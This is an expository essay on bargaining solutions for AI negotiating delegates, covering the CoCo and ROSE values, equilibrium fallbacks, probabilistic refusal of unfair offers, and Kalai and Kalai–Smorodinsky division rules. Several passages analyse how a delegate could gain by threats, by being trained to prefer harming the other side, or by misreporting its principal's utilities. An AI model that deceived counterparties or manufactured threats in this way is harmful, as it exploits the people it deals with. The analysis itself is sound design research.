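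When the players can transfer money, Nash's 1953 model of threats produces the same settlement, and the arithmetic matches Shapley's formula for dividing 100. Kohlberg and Neyman note that their own value also equals the Kalais' value in two-player games, including those with private information. The Kalais added the split into two parts, a version for private information, and a set of axioms that only their value satisfies.

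The CoCo value rewards harmful threats because its competitive part credits a player as much for lowering the other's payoff as for raising its own. Suppose A finds a free way to spoil $60 worth of B's stock, with no effect on A's own sales. A's competitive part rises from −25 to 5, so A now gets 125 and B gets 115. A gains $30 from being able to spoil the stock, without ever doing so. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, gives the general case: a player who acquires an option it doesn't care about, but which the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500. Players who expect to settle by this rule therefore have a reason to keep looking for more harmful threats.

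Like Nash's model, the CoCo rule gives A nothing for a threat that would hurt A more than B. Kalai and Kalai contrast it with a common alternative that calculates separately how much each player could secure alone, and therefore rewards A for being able to hurt B, however much A would lose by doing so. But the CoCo rule can still reward a threat that A would never want to carry out, such as spending 5 to make B lose 40.

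### Whether extra options should ever hurt their owner

For games without private information, Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, list five axioms that together single out the CoCo value:

- The players reach the largest possible total.
- Adding a constant to one player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value.
- A player who comes out ahead in every outcome gets the larger value.
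- Adding an option that only mixes existing options changes nothing.
- Gaining an option never lowers its owner's value.

Diffractor argues for dropping the requirement that an extra option never leaves a player worse off, and the game of Chicken shows why. Two drivers head towards each other. Suppose each gets 5 if both swerve, a driver who goes straight gets 8 while the one who swerves gets 2, and each gets −20 in a crash. If A's car has no steering wheel, through no fault of A's, a sensible B swerves and A gets 8. If A can steer, B can reasonably ask A to swerve half the time, so the extra option lowers A's average to 5. Under the CoCo value, A gets 5 in both cases, because B could threaten to crash into a car that cannot turn, and A would have to transfer 3 to B to prevent that.

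The proof also relies mainly on this axiom. If A could make only its most threatening move, the one that maximises A's payoff minus B's, a sensible B would accept an offer of the CoCo payoffs. By the axiom, giving A its other options back cannot leave it with less, so A gets at least its CoCo value in the full game. The same reasoning applies to B, and since the two values already add up to the largest possible total, each player gets exactly its CoCo value. Diffractor objects to the step that returns A's options, because someone might pay a great deal to a person whom bad luck had locked into firing a weapon but not be willing to pay as much to a person who could choose not to fire it.

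Kalai and Kalai concede that the axiom fails in ordinary game theory, where players cannot make binding deals, but they defend it for an arbitrator. In their example, two neighbours share a lawn. If only one waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5; otherwise both get nothing. The CoCo value is 3 each, so one waters and the other pays 2. Suppose B's sprinkler breaks. A would still gain 1 by watering, so B could refuse to pay and collect 5. The CoCo value stays at 3 each, because an arbitrator who let B collect 5 would give each neighbour a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The Kalais accept that if A owned the lawn and B merely liked looking at it, payoffs of 1 and 5 might be more reasonable.

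Keeping the axiom rewards players for acquiring the means to do harm, but dropping it can reward them for destroying their means to help. AI delegates raise both risks, because a principal could give its delegate new ways to hurt the other side or build one that cannot make concessions.

### Falling back to an equilibrium

Under the CoCo value, A picks its fallback action because it is bad for B and A expects B to settle. If the talks failed, A would wish it had picked something else. To fix this, Diffractor proposes to count only fallbacks that form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions in which each side does the best it can for itself given what the other does. The parties then choose the outcome with the largest total payoff and split the improvement over the fallback equally.

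In the 100-unit example, this separates most threats from outside options without any moral judgment. If A can spend 5 to reduce B's payoff by 40, it does better to keep its 5 when the talks fail, so the fallback is (0, 0) and each side gets 50. If A can instead earn 40 alone, it would do so, so the fallback is (40, 0) and A gets 70. The hot-dog vendors keep their CoCo payoffs, because going to the beach is best for each of them whatever the other does.

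Diffractor prefers a broader version of the Nash equilibrium called a correlated equilibrium, in which the players may act on a shared random signal and neither gains by departing from the action it assigns them. In Chicken, a coin flip could decide which driver goes straight and which swerves. The method already assumes that the parties can coordinate on an agreement, so assuming that they can also coordinate on a fallback adds little. Computers can also find correlated equilibria quickly, while finding Nash equilibria is hard in general.

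The main difficulty is that a game can have many equilibria. In Chicken, one equilibrium has A going straight while B swerves, which gives A 8 and B 2. The other reverses the roles and the payoffs. Both already reach the largest total of 10, so bargaining can add nothing and the choice of fallback fully determines what each player gets. Diffractor offers no principled way to choose. One commenter suggested bargaining over the fallback first, then over the fallback for that bargain, in the hope that the range narrows each time. Another suggested using what happens in practice when negotiations fail, though nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoided.

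With more than two players, the method also requires a value for what each possible team could get without the others, and this value depends on what the others do. They might unite against the team, act separately, or fight among themselves. Diffractor leaves open which assumption is right, and each one still has its own set of equilibria.

Another problem is that parties may change their preferences before the talks. If A's delegate benefits even slightly from making B 1,000 worse off, harming B becomes its best action when the talks fail, and the fallback point includes the full harm. The commenter who raised this did not consider it a strong objection, because the method gives the parties no reason to report their preferences honestly anyway. The problem is more serious for AI delegates than for people, because a developer can change what a delegate is trained to pursue. A principal could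 gain about 500 by giving its delegate a slight preference for harming the other party.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (short for random-order surplus extraction), removes this sudden jump. In the simplest case, only A can act and B can only pay. B pays A just enough to choose the action with the largest combined payoff. A ends up with the most it could have earned by acting only in its own interest, and B keeps the rest. The table shows what A gets under each rule if it can make B lose 1,000 and both sides otherwise have nothing.

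| What A itself gets from harming B | CoCo value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 499.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 500 | Anything from 0 to 500 | 0 |
| 1 | 500.5 | 500.5 | 1 |

Under the ROSE value, A is compensated for what it gives up, and the amount does not depend on how much B could lose. Diffractor proves that, in this one-sided case, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies five conditions: each side gets at least what it can guarantee itself, the parties waste nothing, adding duplicate options does not change the outcome, A is never worse off for gaining an option, and being able to destroy payoffs without giving anything up does not change the outcome.

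The proof starts with a game in which A can press a button that gives both sides their ROSE payoffs, or take any of its original actions that leave B at least as well off as the button does. The amounts the two sides can guarantee themselves add up to the whole total, so they must get the ROSE payoffs. The proof then gives A a free ability to destroy either side's payoff, which by assumption changes nothing. Next it adds A's remaining original actions. Each of these is no better for either side than pressing the button and destroying something, so they are duplicates and also change nothing. Finally, the proof removes the button and the ability to destroy. Losing options cannot help A, but A can still guarantee itself the same payoff, so B gets the rest, as before.

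When both sides can act, the calculation has four steps:

1. Pick one side at random to have the initiative.
2. That side commits to an action, expecting the other to reply purely in its own interest. It then pays the other just enough to make the reply that maximises their total instead, and keeps what remains. It chooses the action that leaves it the most.
3. The other side proposes the best outcome overall, guarantees the first side the amount it would have kept, and takes everything above that.
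4. Average the results over the two possible orders.

If A has the initiative in the vendors' game, it commits to the beach. B would earn 100 by joining it there, but the pair would make 180 if B went to the airport, so A can pay B 100 to go there and keep 80. B then proposes the best plan, worth 240, gives A 80 and keeps 160. If B has the initiative, it commits to the beach, where A would earn 50 by following. B pays A 50 to go to the airport instead and keeps 190. On average across the two cases, A gets 65 and B gets 175.

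| | CoCo value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors as described | 95 / 145 | 95 / 145 | 65 / 175 |
| A can also spoil $60 of B's stock for free | 125 / 115 | Between 95 / 145 and 125 / 115 | 65 / 175 |

Spoiling the stock does not help A because it lowers both the total and B's payoff from its best reply by 60, so the difference that A can keep stays at 80. Even when nobody makes a threat, A gets 30 less than under the other rules. Competing at the beach costs B 100 and earns A only 10 more than at the airport, and the ROSE value gives A less credit for that damage. A principal whose bargaining strength comes from tough but legal competition would therefore also do worse under this rule.

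The protection is weaker when A can choose where to harm B. Suppose A can wipe out B's takings at the beach but not at the airport. When A has the initiative, it can push B to the airport and keep 100 instead of 80, which raises its average under the ROSE value from 65 to 75. The CoCo value would give A 130. Under the ROSE value, A gains nothing more by making the threat more destructive, because the side with the initiative never gets more than its best payoff in the original game without payments.

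Under the ROSE value, disagreement payoffs only limit how much the other side can ask for. If A can earn 40 alone, B can ask for at most 60 of the 100, so A gets 70 and B gets 30. If failed talks would cost A 5 and B 120, but B has no money beyond its share of the 100, each side's limit stays at 100 and each gets 50. However, if B can pay from its own pocket, A could ask for as much as 220, and the ROSE settlement gives A 107.5, the same as Nash's rule. A delegate with access to its principal's bank account would therefore lose this protection when extortion is most profitable.

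One reader objected that the ROSE value gives too little to anyone who only has help to offer. Under ROSE, a baker gets one cent for bread he would otherwise throw away. If he negotiates before baking, when the ingredients will cost him a dollar, he gets $1.01. But in a game where the buyer and seller must agree on a price or make no deal, the ROSE price for an item worth 5 to the seller and 13 to the buyer is 9, halfway between the two values. The baker's profit therefore depends on whether the designer treats naming a price as a move in the game.

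Without money, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE outcomes, so the parties may still have to negotiate over which to use. In Diffractor's first attempt to handle groups larger than two, a member who lost 1 by cooperating, and without whom everyone else got nothing, ended up nearly 1 worse off than if he had refused. Averaging over every possible order of the players fixed this, but Diffractor could not prove that a solution always exists when the group cannot use money.

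### Threats that an agent would choose in advance

The equilibrium fallback and the ROSE value both assume that a threat nobody would want to carry out should not count. A commenter on Diffractor's proposal challenged this assumption using updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that would be best in advance and follows it even when a particular step is bad for the agent at the time. If committing to go straight in Chicken makes other drivers swerve often enough, it is the best policy for such an agent. The agent will then go straight when the talks fail, so its threat is not empty.

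The argument shows that some threats that do not look credible are real, but B can choose a policy in advance too. A's commitment helps A only if drivers like B tend to swerve. If B's policy is never to reward a threat, A's commitment just leads to crashes. Two drivers who both refuse on principle to give in will also crash, each regarding the other as the one making the threat. Kalai and Kalai accept that such contradictory commitments exist, and see the CoCo value as a way for an arbitrator to balance them.

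DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), expects advanced AI systems to be able to make commitments that people cannot. In his model, agents can commit to rules that depend on each other's rules. For example, one agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. He does not assume that the agents know each other's commitments before making their own, or that they reach an equilibrium. They may commit to incompatible demands, and then each carries out whatever it committed to do if the talks failed. If he is right, a designer cannot rely on the other side's fallback being part of a Nash equilibrium, but can still decide how their own delegate responds to one that isn't.

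### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Several writers on these questions favour a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. Consider an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the responder refuses unfair offers just often enough that proposers do not profit from making them. *Ultimatum Game* explains why two simpler policies fail for a responder who thinks half is fair. If it refused every offer below $5 out of $10, two agents whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would end up with nothing. If it accepted every offer, proposers who expected this would offer almost nothing. The page describes Yudkowsky's policy as an informal suggestion that nobody has derived from a full theory of decision.

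Suppose A demands 60 of the 100 and B considers 50 fair. If B accepts with probability p and A gets nothing after a refusal, A expects 60p. This is less than 50 when p is below 5/6, so B refuses slightly more than one time in six. *Probabilistic Negotiation* uses the same figure for a 6:4 offer and recommends going a little further below 5/7 for a 7:3 offer, so that larger demands do progressively worse. The aim is to make unfair demands unprofitable without punishing them, since they may be honest mistakes. B expects about 33 from this policy, compared with 40 if it always accepted and nothing if it always refused.

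If A gets something after a refusal, B should accept with a probability below (f − d)/(x − d), where x is A's demand, f is the share B considers fair for A, and d is what A gets after a refusal. Suppose B considers 50 fair, and A demands 67.5 and has committed to giving up 5 to make B lose 40 if B refuses. Then d is −5 and the limit is 55/72.5, or about 76%. At that limit, B refuses about 24% of the time and expects only 15, because it loses 40 whenever it refuses. Accepting every time would give it 32.5.

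Compared with giving in, B gains 17.5 from the policy when it deters A, who then settles for 50, and loses 17.5 when A makes the threat anyway. B therefore benefits only if the policy deters more than half of those who would otherwise have threatened it. The same threshold applies to the threat of a 120 loss to B, but the stakes are higher because B's expected payoff is −65 each time deterrence fails.

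B also needs a standard of fairness that does not depend on the threat. If B took the CoCo value as fair, it would regard 67.5 as A's due and never refuse. The reference point that the policy enforces must therefore come from elsewhere. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* and makes this input explicit by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited.

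A proposer might try to get around the policy by sending a delegate with no authority to discuss terms, much as companies use customer service staff who cannot grant refunds. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argues that an agent need not respond to such tactics in a way that encourages them. On this view, B should treat the delegate's limits as its principal's choice and refuse as often as it would have refused the principal. The case resembles the Chicken example, with a driver who has removed the steering wheel on purpose. B needs some way to tell deliberate limits from accidental ones, and principals have an incentive to present deliberate limits as accidental.

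Deterrence also depends on what each side can see. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a party that claims resources and a responder that observes the claim imperfectly, then accepts or contests it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both know each other's preferences, and it is more likely when the responder observes the claim less clearly. If the two meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when both see the signal it acts on, but deterrence may be impossible when only the responder sees it. This is a reason for a delegate that refuses some offers at random to publish its refusal rule and let the other side check the estimate of the total behind each refusal.

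## Egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky division rules

A designer can also keep the baseline payoffs and change the rule for dividing the gains above them. The choice of rule matters when the parties value what they are dividing differently, or when one side cannot make side payments to the other.

### Two definitions

Two parties bargain over a set S of available payoff pairs, with disagreement point (dA, dB). The egalitarian solution gives them (dA + t, dB + t), where t is the largest equal gain S allows. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied the wider family of rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, such as two to one. The egalitarian solution is the one-to-one case.

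The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also needs each side's largest hoped-for payoff. MA is the most that A could get from any agreement that leaves B with at least dB, and MB is the most that B could get on the same terms. Both sides then cover the same fraction r of the distance to their best hope, with r as large as S allows:

(dA + r(MA − dA), dB + r(MB − dB)).

When the parties can pay each other freely, each side's largest possible gain is the whole surplus, 100 − dA − dB. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of its largest gain, so here it gives them equal amounts, as the egalitarian rule does. Nash's product is also largest when the surplus is split in half, so the three rules agree.

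The rules can give different divisions. Suppose A and B divide one unit of a good. A's utility is its share x. B's utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − x), so B values its first small portion much more than its last. The table gives A's share under each rule.

| Situation | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has anything without a deal | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
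| A can secure 0.4 alone | 0.800 | 0.771 | 0.822 |
| A can lower B's utility by 0.5 at no cost to itself | 0.811 | 0.699 | 0.866 |

In the first row, each side's highest possible utility is 1, so the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both choose the share x at which x = √(1 − x), about 0.618. Nash's rule depends on proportional changes in utility. At that share, moving another hundredth of the unit to A raises A's utility by 1.6% and lowers B's by only 1.3%, so Nash's rule raises A's share to two thirds.

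An outside option of 0.4 raises A's share by 0.204 under the egalitarian rule, 0.153 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 0.133 under Nash. A designer who picked the egalitarian rule to protect the weaker party would have made the settlement more sensitive to A's strength. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule responds least to the threat in the last row. The threat lowers B's starting point, but it also raises B's maximum possible gain from 1 to 1.5, so a gain of any given size is a smaller fraction of that maximum.

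### What monotonicity protects

Each rule drops a different one of Nash's conditions. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the conditions on scale, efficiency and symmetry. They replaced the condition that removing unchosen options doesn't change the outcome with a monotonicity condition, and proved that only one rule meets all four.

Suppose A and B can choose among three deals or toss a weighted coin between them. One deal is worth 100 to A and nothing to B, another is worth nothing to A and 100 to B, and a compromise is worth 75 to each. All three rules pick the compromise. Then a new deal becomes available, worth 100 to A and 70 to B. For any given payoff to A, B can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Nash's rule nevertheless picks the new deal, so B's payoff drops from 75 to 70. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky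 rules give each side 76.9.

Under Nash's rule, B would therefore have a reason to hide the discovery or block it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky condition removes that reason only when the new options leave A's best hope unchanged. If the new deal is worth 200 to B and nothing to A, B's best hope doubles, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution cuts A from 75 to 54.5 while B rises to 109.1. Nash's rule gives A 60 and B 100. A loses substantially just because the new deal is possible, even though A would never have accepted it.

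The egalitarian solution stays at 75 each. Under this rule, new options never make either side worse off as long as the fallbacks do not change. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the idea to groups in which any subset of members can cooperate, and showed that, given some other weak conditions, egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones.

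The guarantee has two drawbacks. First, insisting on equal gains can waste possible gains. If no deal gives A more than 50, and B could get 80 in the same deal, a strict reading of the rule gives each side 50 and wastes 30. Designers can fix this by maximizing the smaller gain first and then the larger one. The second drawback is more serious: the egalitarian rule violates Nash's scale invariance condition.

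Kalai's rules also give the same result whether the parties settle everything at once or in stages, which matters for long negotiations. Suppose A and B first divide half of the unit, then use that result as the disagreement point while they divide the other half. Under the egalitarian rule, A still ends with 0.618. A's share falls from 0.667 to 0.607 under Nash's rule, and from 0.618 to 0.578 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Under either of these rules, B's delegate would want to bargain in stages and A's delegate would want to settle everything at once, so the two could put a lot of effort into fighting over the agenda.

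### Threats under a different rule

Both rules still measure gains from the disagreement point, so parties can still benefit from threats. This dependence can even be used to derive the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (Rachmilevitch, 2010) does so by replacing the original monotonicity condition with one about fallbacks (roughly, that a better fallback should not get its owner a worse deal) and a limited version of the condition on unchosen options.

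The reward does vary between rules, though, when the victim cannot pay with its own money. Suppose neither side has any money beyond the 100, but A can still harm B. The table gives A's settlement under each rule and adds equal sacrifice, a rule under which each side falls short of the largest payoff it could hope for by the same amount.

| What A can do without a deal | Nash | Egalitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal sacrifice |
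|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn 40 alone | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Spend 5 to cost B 40 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 57.1 | 50 |
| Spend 5 to cost B 120 | 100 | 100 | 67.7 | 50 |
| Spend 5 to cost B 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 91.3 | 50 |

In the third row, the repaired egalitarian rule gives A everything because A still gains less than B. A ends up 105 above its fallback, while B, which gets nothing, ends up 120 above its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule reduces the effect of a moderate threat, but A can get most of the 100 by finding a worse threat.

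Equal sacrifice gives A full credit for what it can earn alone and nothing for its ability to harm B. The disagreement point matters only where it limits what the other side can hope for. If A can earn 40 alone, B can hope for at most 60. If A can only hurt B, A can hope for at most 100 with or without the threat. This protection disappears when B has a bank account, because B would then pay more than 100 to avoid the harm, and A's best hope rises with the size of that harm. With free payments, equal sacrifice gives A 67.5 for the threat to cost B 40, as the other three rules do. The ROSE value has the same weakness.

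Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, asked how the choice of division rule affects how much labour each side puts into threats. In their model, two sides claim the same land, and each divides its labour between making guns and making goods. More guns raise a side's chance of winning a war, and so improve its fallback, but leave less labour for making goods. Once both sides have armed, they divide the land by a rule they knew in advance.

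When the two sides are identical, each gets half the land under any of the rules, so the guns are wasted. Anbarci and colleagues proved that the egalitarian rule leads to the most arming, equal sacrifice to the least, and Kalai–Smorodinsky to an amount in between. Under the egalitarian rule, both sides bear the cost of a gun, because it shrinks the surplus they share, but only the gun's owner gets a better fallback. Anbarci and colleagues did not prove a result for Nash's rule, but in simulations it behaved more like Kalai–Smorodinsky than like either of the others.

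The ranking depends on the sides being alike. If they differ enough, no rule is best for both. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds trade to a similar model and finds a second exception. When the gains from trade are large, the egalitarian rule, equal sacrifice, or both can support peace without arming, whereas Nash's rule always leads to some arming. The evidence against the egalitarian rule is therefore strongest for evenly matched rivals with little to gain from trade.

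### Whose units

In the curved example with no fallbacks, doubling B's utilities doesn't change which shares B prefers or which gambles it would accept. Nash's rule still gives A 0.667 and Kalai–Smorodinsky still gives it 0.618. But the egalitarian rule now gives A 0.828, the share at which x = 2√(1 − x), because B appears to gain twice as much from every portion.

The egalitarian rule therefore needs the common scale for satisfaction that Nash left out. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, explains that, on the usual view, any rule that compares satisfaction between people must be sensitive to independent changes in each party's units.

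Under the egalitarian rule, a delegate gains by understating what a deal is worth to its principal. If B's delegate halves its reported numbers, A's share drops from 0.618 to 0.390. Reporting a tenth of the true numbers cuts it to 0.095. A's delegate can do the same, and only the ratio between the two scales counts, so neither has a reason to stop. Firms can use money as a common unit, but that treats a thousand dollars as equally important to a street vendor and an airline. Another fix is to rescale each side's gains to run from 0 at its fallback to 1 at the best outcome it could hope for, which turns the egalitarian rule into the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

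Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, show how much units can matter outside negotiation. They treat training one prediction model for several groups of people as a bargain among the groups. The fallback is a crude baseline prediction, and each group's best possible outcome is a model built for it alone. In their example, a model predicts income from age for white and non-white workers in North Dakota, and the possible improvement over the baseline is about ten times larger for the non-white group. Equal absolute improvements would give the white group nearly all of its possible improvement and the non-white group only a small fraction of its own.

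Equal sacrifice has the opposite fault here, giving the non-white group 82% of its possible improvement and leaving the white group worse off than under the baseline, at −74%. This breaks the participation constraint, which can happen because each group's best hope is a model chosen without regard to whether the other group would accept it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each group 57%. Han and colleagues note that with more than two parties this rule can have several answers, some of them wasteful, so it needs a tie-breaking rule that raises the worst-off party's fraction first, then the next worst, and so on.

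### Misreporting what a side hopes for

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a delegate gains nothing by multiplying all its numbers by ten, but it can gain by exaggerating one of them. In the three-deal example, the compromise is worth 75 to each side. If B's delegate claims that B's favourite deal is worth 200 instead of 100, the rule selects a lottery with a 73% chance of the compromise and a 27% chance of B's favourite. B's true payoff rises from 75 to 81.8, and A's falls from 75 to 54.5. The lie is hard to catch because it concerns a deal that the parties will probably never carry out. The same lie raises B's payoff to 80 under Nash's rule, but leaves both sides at 75 under the egalitarian rule.

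B can also lie about the shape of its preferences. In the curved example, B does badly because its utility rises steeply at first and then flattens, which is how economists describe a person who dislikes risk. If B's delegate claims that B values every portion equally, B's share rises from 0.382 to 0.5 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and from 0.333 to 0.5 under Nash. In 1979, the economists Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian studied two parties who divide a single good and can report any utility function that does not show a taste for gambling. Under both rules, each party does best to claim that it is indifferent to risk, whatever the other reports, and when both do this, each gets half.

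Here lying removes a penalty that many people would call unfair, since it falls on whoever is more afraid of ending up with nothing. The result is less neat with several goods, where Joel Sobel showed in 1981 that the outcomes of the reporting game include the allocation that a competitive market would produce if both parties started with equal incomes. That allocation is also a respectable standard of fairness, but it is only one of several possible outcomes, so the parties might not reach it.

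A designer who does not want to rely on lies cancelling out can look for a procedure in which no one gains by lying. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag, 2025) measures how much efficiency such procedures lose when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item. If both values were public, the parties could trade whenever it was worthwhile and split the gain equally. With private values, they must forgo some worthwhile trades.

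Suppose the seller has no cost and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A fixed price of 0.2 gives the seller an average gain of 0.16 and the buyer 0.32. The highest possible average gains are 0.25 for the seller and 0.5 for the buyer, so each gets the same share of its maximum, 64%, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires. The total gain is 96% of what is possible. The egalitarian rule requires equal average gains, which would take a price of one third and lower the total to 89%.

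The gap can be far larger. Suppose half of all buyers value the item at 2 or more, a tenth at 10 or more, and so on up to a maximum of a million. The seller then expects to gain at most 1 whatever price it charges, so requiring equal gains limits the total to 2. Trading at a price of zero would create 14.8, so the requirement loses more than 86% of the possible gain. Babaioff and colleagues prove that the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard never loses this much. For any pattern of values, some truthful procedure gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain and achieves at least half the total gain of the best truthful procedure. One such procedure tosses a weighted coin to decide which side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Half is the best guarantee possible in general, but the figure is at least 85% when the seller has no cost and the buyer's values follow one of the common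 patterns.

This is an advantage of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule over the egalitarian one for a delegate that sells the same thing to many strangers. But it assumes that the designer knows how values are spread across buyers, because the best hopes are averages over that spread.

### When the mediator has no numbers

Many principals could not accurately report a utility function even if they wanted to. A manager can usually say which of two draft contracts is better, but not how much better it is. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag et al., 2025) studies a mediator that knows only the direction in which each party would most like to move the current proposal. The mediator can estimate that direction by suggesting small changes and asking each party whether it prefers them.

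They prove that no procedure limited to this information can find the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every problem. Their example has one number to settle, such as a delivery date between 0 and 1. A wants 0 and B wants 1. Each party's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred date, or 1 if the talks fail. Both rules choose 0.5. If A's loss is instead the fourth power of the distance, A still wants to move toward 0 from any proposal and B toward 1, so the mediator gets the same information as before. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is now 0.618 and the Nash solution is about 0.6. A procedure that gives the same output in both cases must be wrong in at least one.

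Gupta and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the mediator moves the proposal in each party's preferred direction and gives more weight to a party the farther the proposal is from its favourite. In the example, the pulls balance at 0.5 in both cases, so a party gains nothing by exaggerating the strength of its preference. A party can still gain by lying about its favourite. If A's true favourite is 0.2, the balance is at 0.6, but A can bring the date to 0.5 by claiming that its favourite is 0.

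The payoffs from failed talks do not appear in this formula, so neither a threat nor a genuine outside option can change the result. If A could get terms elsewhere that it likes as much as a date of 0.3, it would leave rather than accept 0.5, so the procedure would need a separate participation constraint.

### Where equal treatment comes from

The case for Kalai's rule has so far rested on what it protects, but *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) derives the same rule from selfish behaviour. The model follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw bargaining as a contest in which each side tries to convince the other that it cannot back down. Two players announce demands on a pie. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what they demanded. If not, each chooses whether to stick to their demand or accept the other's offer, and the penalty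 for backing down grows with the size of the concession. If both stick, they start again in the next period, and both lose from the delay.

Dutta considers agreements that the players would not both want to renegotiate. As the cost of conceding becomes very high, only one such division remains, and it is one of Kalai's proportional solutions. The proportions depend on the players' patience and their costs of conceding. In the simplest version, where utility is just the share, each player's share is proportional to k/(1 − δ), where k is its cost per unit conceded and δ is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps if it arrives one period later. Player A can profit from raising its demand slightly if B would rather concede than wait and A would rather wait than retreat, so an agreement is stable only when neither player can do this.

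The two sides get equal shares in this model only when they are equally well placed to commit. If they are equally patient but A loses twice as much by conceding, A gets two thirds. A principal could therefore gain by building a delegate that loses a great deal by conceding, which is much like building one that cannot concede. The result supports Kalai's rule as a prediction about hard bargainers, but it does not support the one-to-one version as a norm, so a designer who wants equal gains needs another basis for equality.

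Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky assumed equal gains in symmetric problems through the symmetry condition. Philosophers have objected that rationality does not require symmetry. Suppose A and B each demand a share of 100 and get it if the demands total no more than 100. If B expects A to demand 70, B does best to demand 30, and if A expects B to demand 30, A does best to demand 70. Every other pair of demands that adds up to 100 is stable in the same way. Without symmetry, Nash's remaining conditions allow the two gains to have different weights in the product, and suitable weights can give A any share. Schelling had already argued in 1959 that game theory should abandon symmetry.

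The usual defence of symmetry is that a symmetrical problem gives no reason to treat the parties differently, so a theory that uses only the information in the problem has to treat them alike. This seems right about the theory, but real principals know things it leaves out, such as who got the better terms last time, and it is not irrational to act on them.

The objection is most serious for those who wanted to derive justice from rational choice alone. In Gauthier's version, the parties choose the agreement that minimizes the largest relative concession, meaning the share of its hoped-for gain that a side gives up. For two parties this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and in the curved example each side concedes 38.2%. If equal concessions are a moral requirement and not a rational one, Gauthier's division rule, like his starting point, assumes some of the fairness his bargain was meant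 to explain. A designer of delegates has an easier task because it can openly adopt symmetry as a norm. But it cannot tell a principal used to getting 70 that any rational party would accept 50.

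## Choosing the terms behind a veil of ignorance

A principal that expects to get 70 has little reason to accept an equal split, but it might choose one out of self-interest if it did not know whether it would get the 70 or the 30. The economist Ken Binmore (2007) compares choosing behind Rawls's veil of ignorance to a lottery over places in society. A rule that abandons whoever comes last looks unattractive when you might draw the last place yourself.

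The veil of ignorance suits delegates because an archived version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the people behind the veil as agents or trustees, who choose the principles that would be best for those they represent. A designer could list the positions a party might occupy in the delegate's negotiations, then work out what each position would get under each candidate rule, counting any money spent on threats. The designer picks the rule that a principal would prefer without knowing its position, and the delegate keeps to that rule after it learns whether its principal is strong or weak.

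### An even chance of being strong

Suppose a rule that rewards strength gives 70 to the strong side and 30 to the weak side, and a principal has an even chance of being on either side. The average is 50, so a risk-neutral principal, who cares only about the average, is indifferent between this rule and an equal split. Most people value each extra unit less than the one before. If the principal's utility is the square root of what it gets, its expected utility under the rule is (√70 + √30)/2, or 6.92, the same as from a certain 47.9. It therefore prefers the equal split, which gives it a certain 50.

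Now suppose the difference in strength comes from threats. Neither side gets anything without a deal, but the strong side can make the weak side lose 60, and the weak side can make the strong side lose 20. Nash's rule again gives the strong side 70 and the weak side 30. If each side first has to spend 5 on the means to carry out its threat, they end up with 65 and 25.

| Rule | Strong side | Weak side | Average | Worth to a principal with square-root utility |
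|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no threats | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Settlement by strength, at no cost | 70 | 30 | 50 | 47.9 |
| Settlement by strength, each side spends 5 on threats | 65 | 25 | 45 | 42.7 |

Both kinds of principal now prefer to ban threats. By allowing them, the risk-neutral principal would lose 5 on average, and the cautious one would lose the equivalent of 7.3. This result depends on the veil, because a principal that knows it is the stronger side still prefers the 65 it gets with threats to the 50 it gets without them. Without the veil, both sides would want a ban only if the losses they could inflict on each other differed by less than 10, because the stronger side would then gain less from its stronger threat than the 5 it loses by allowing threats.

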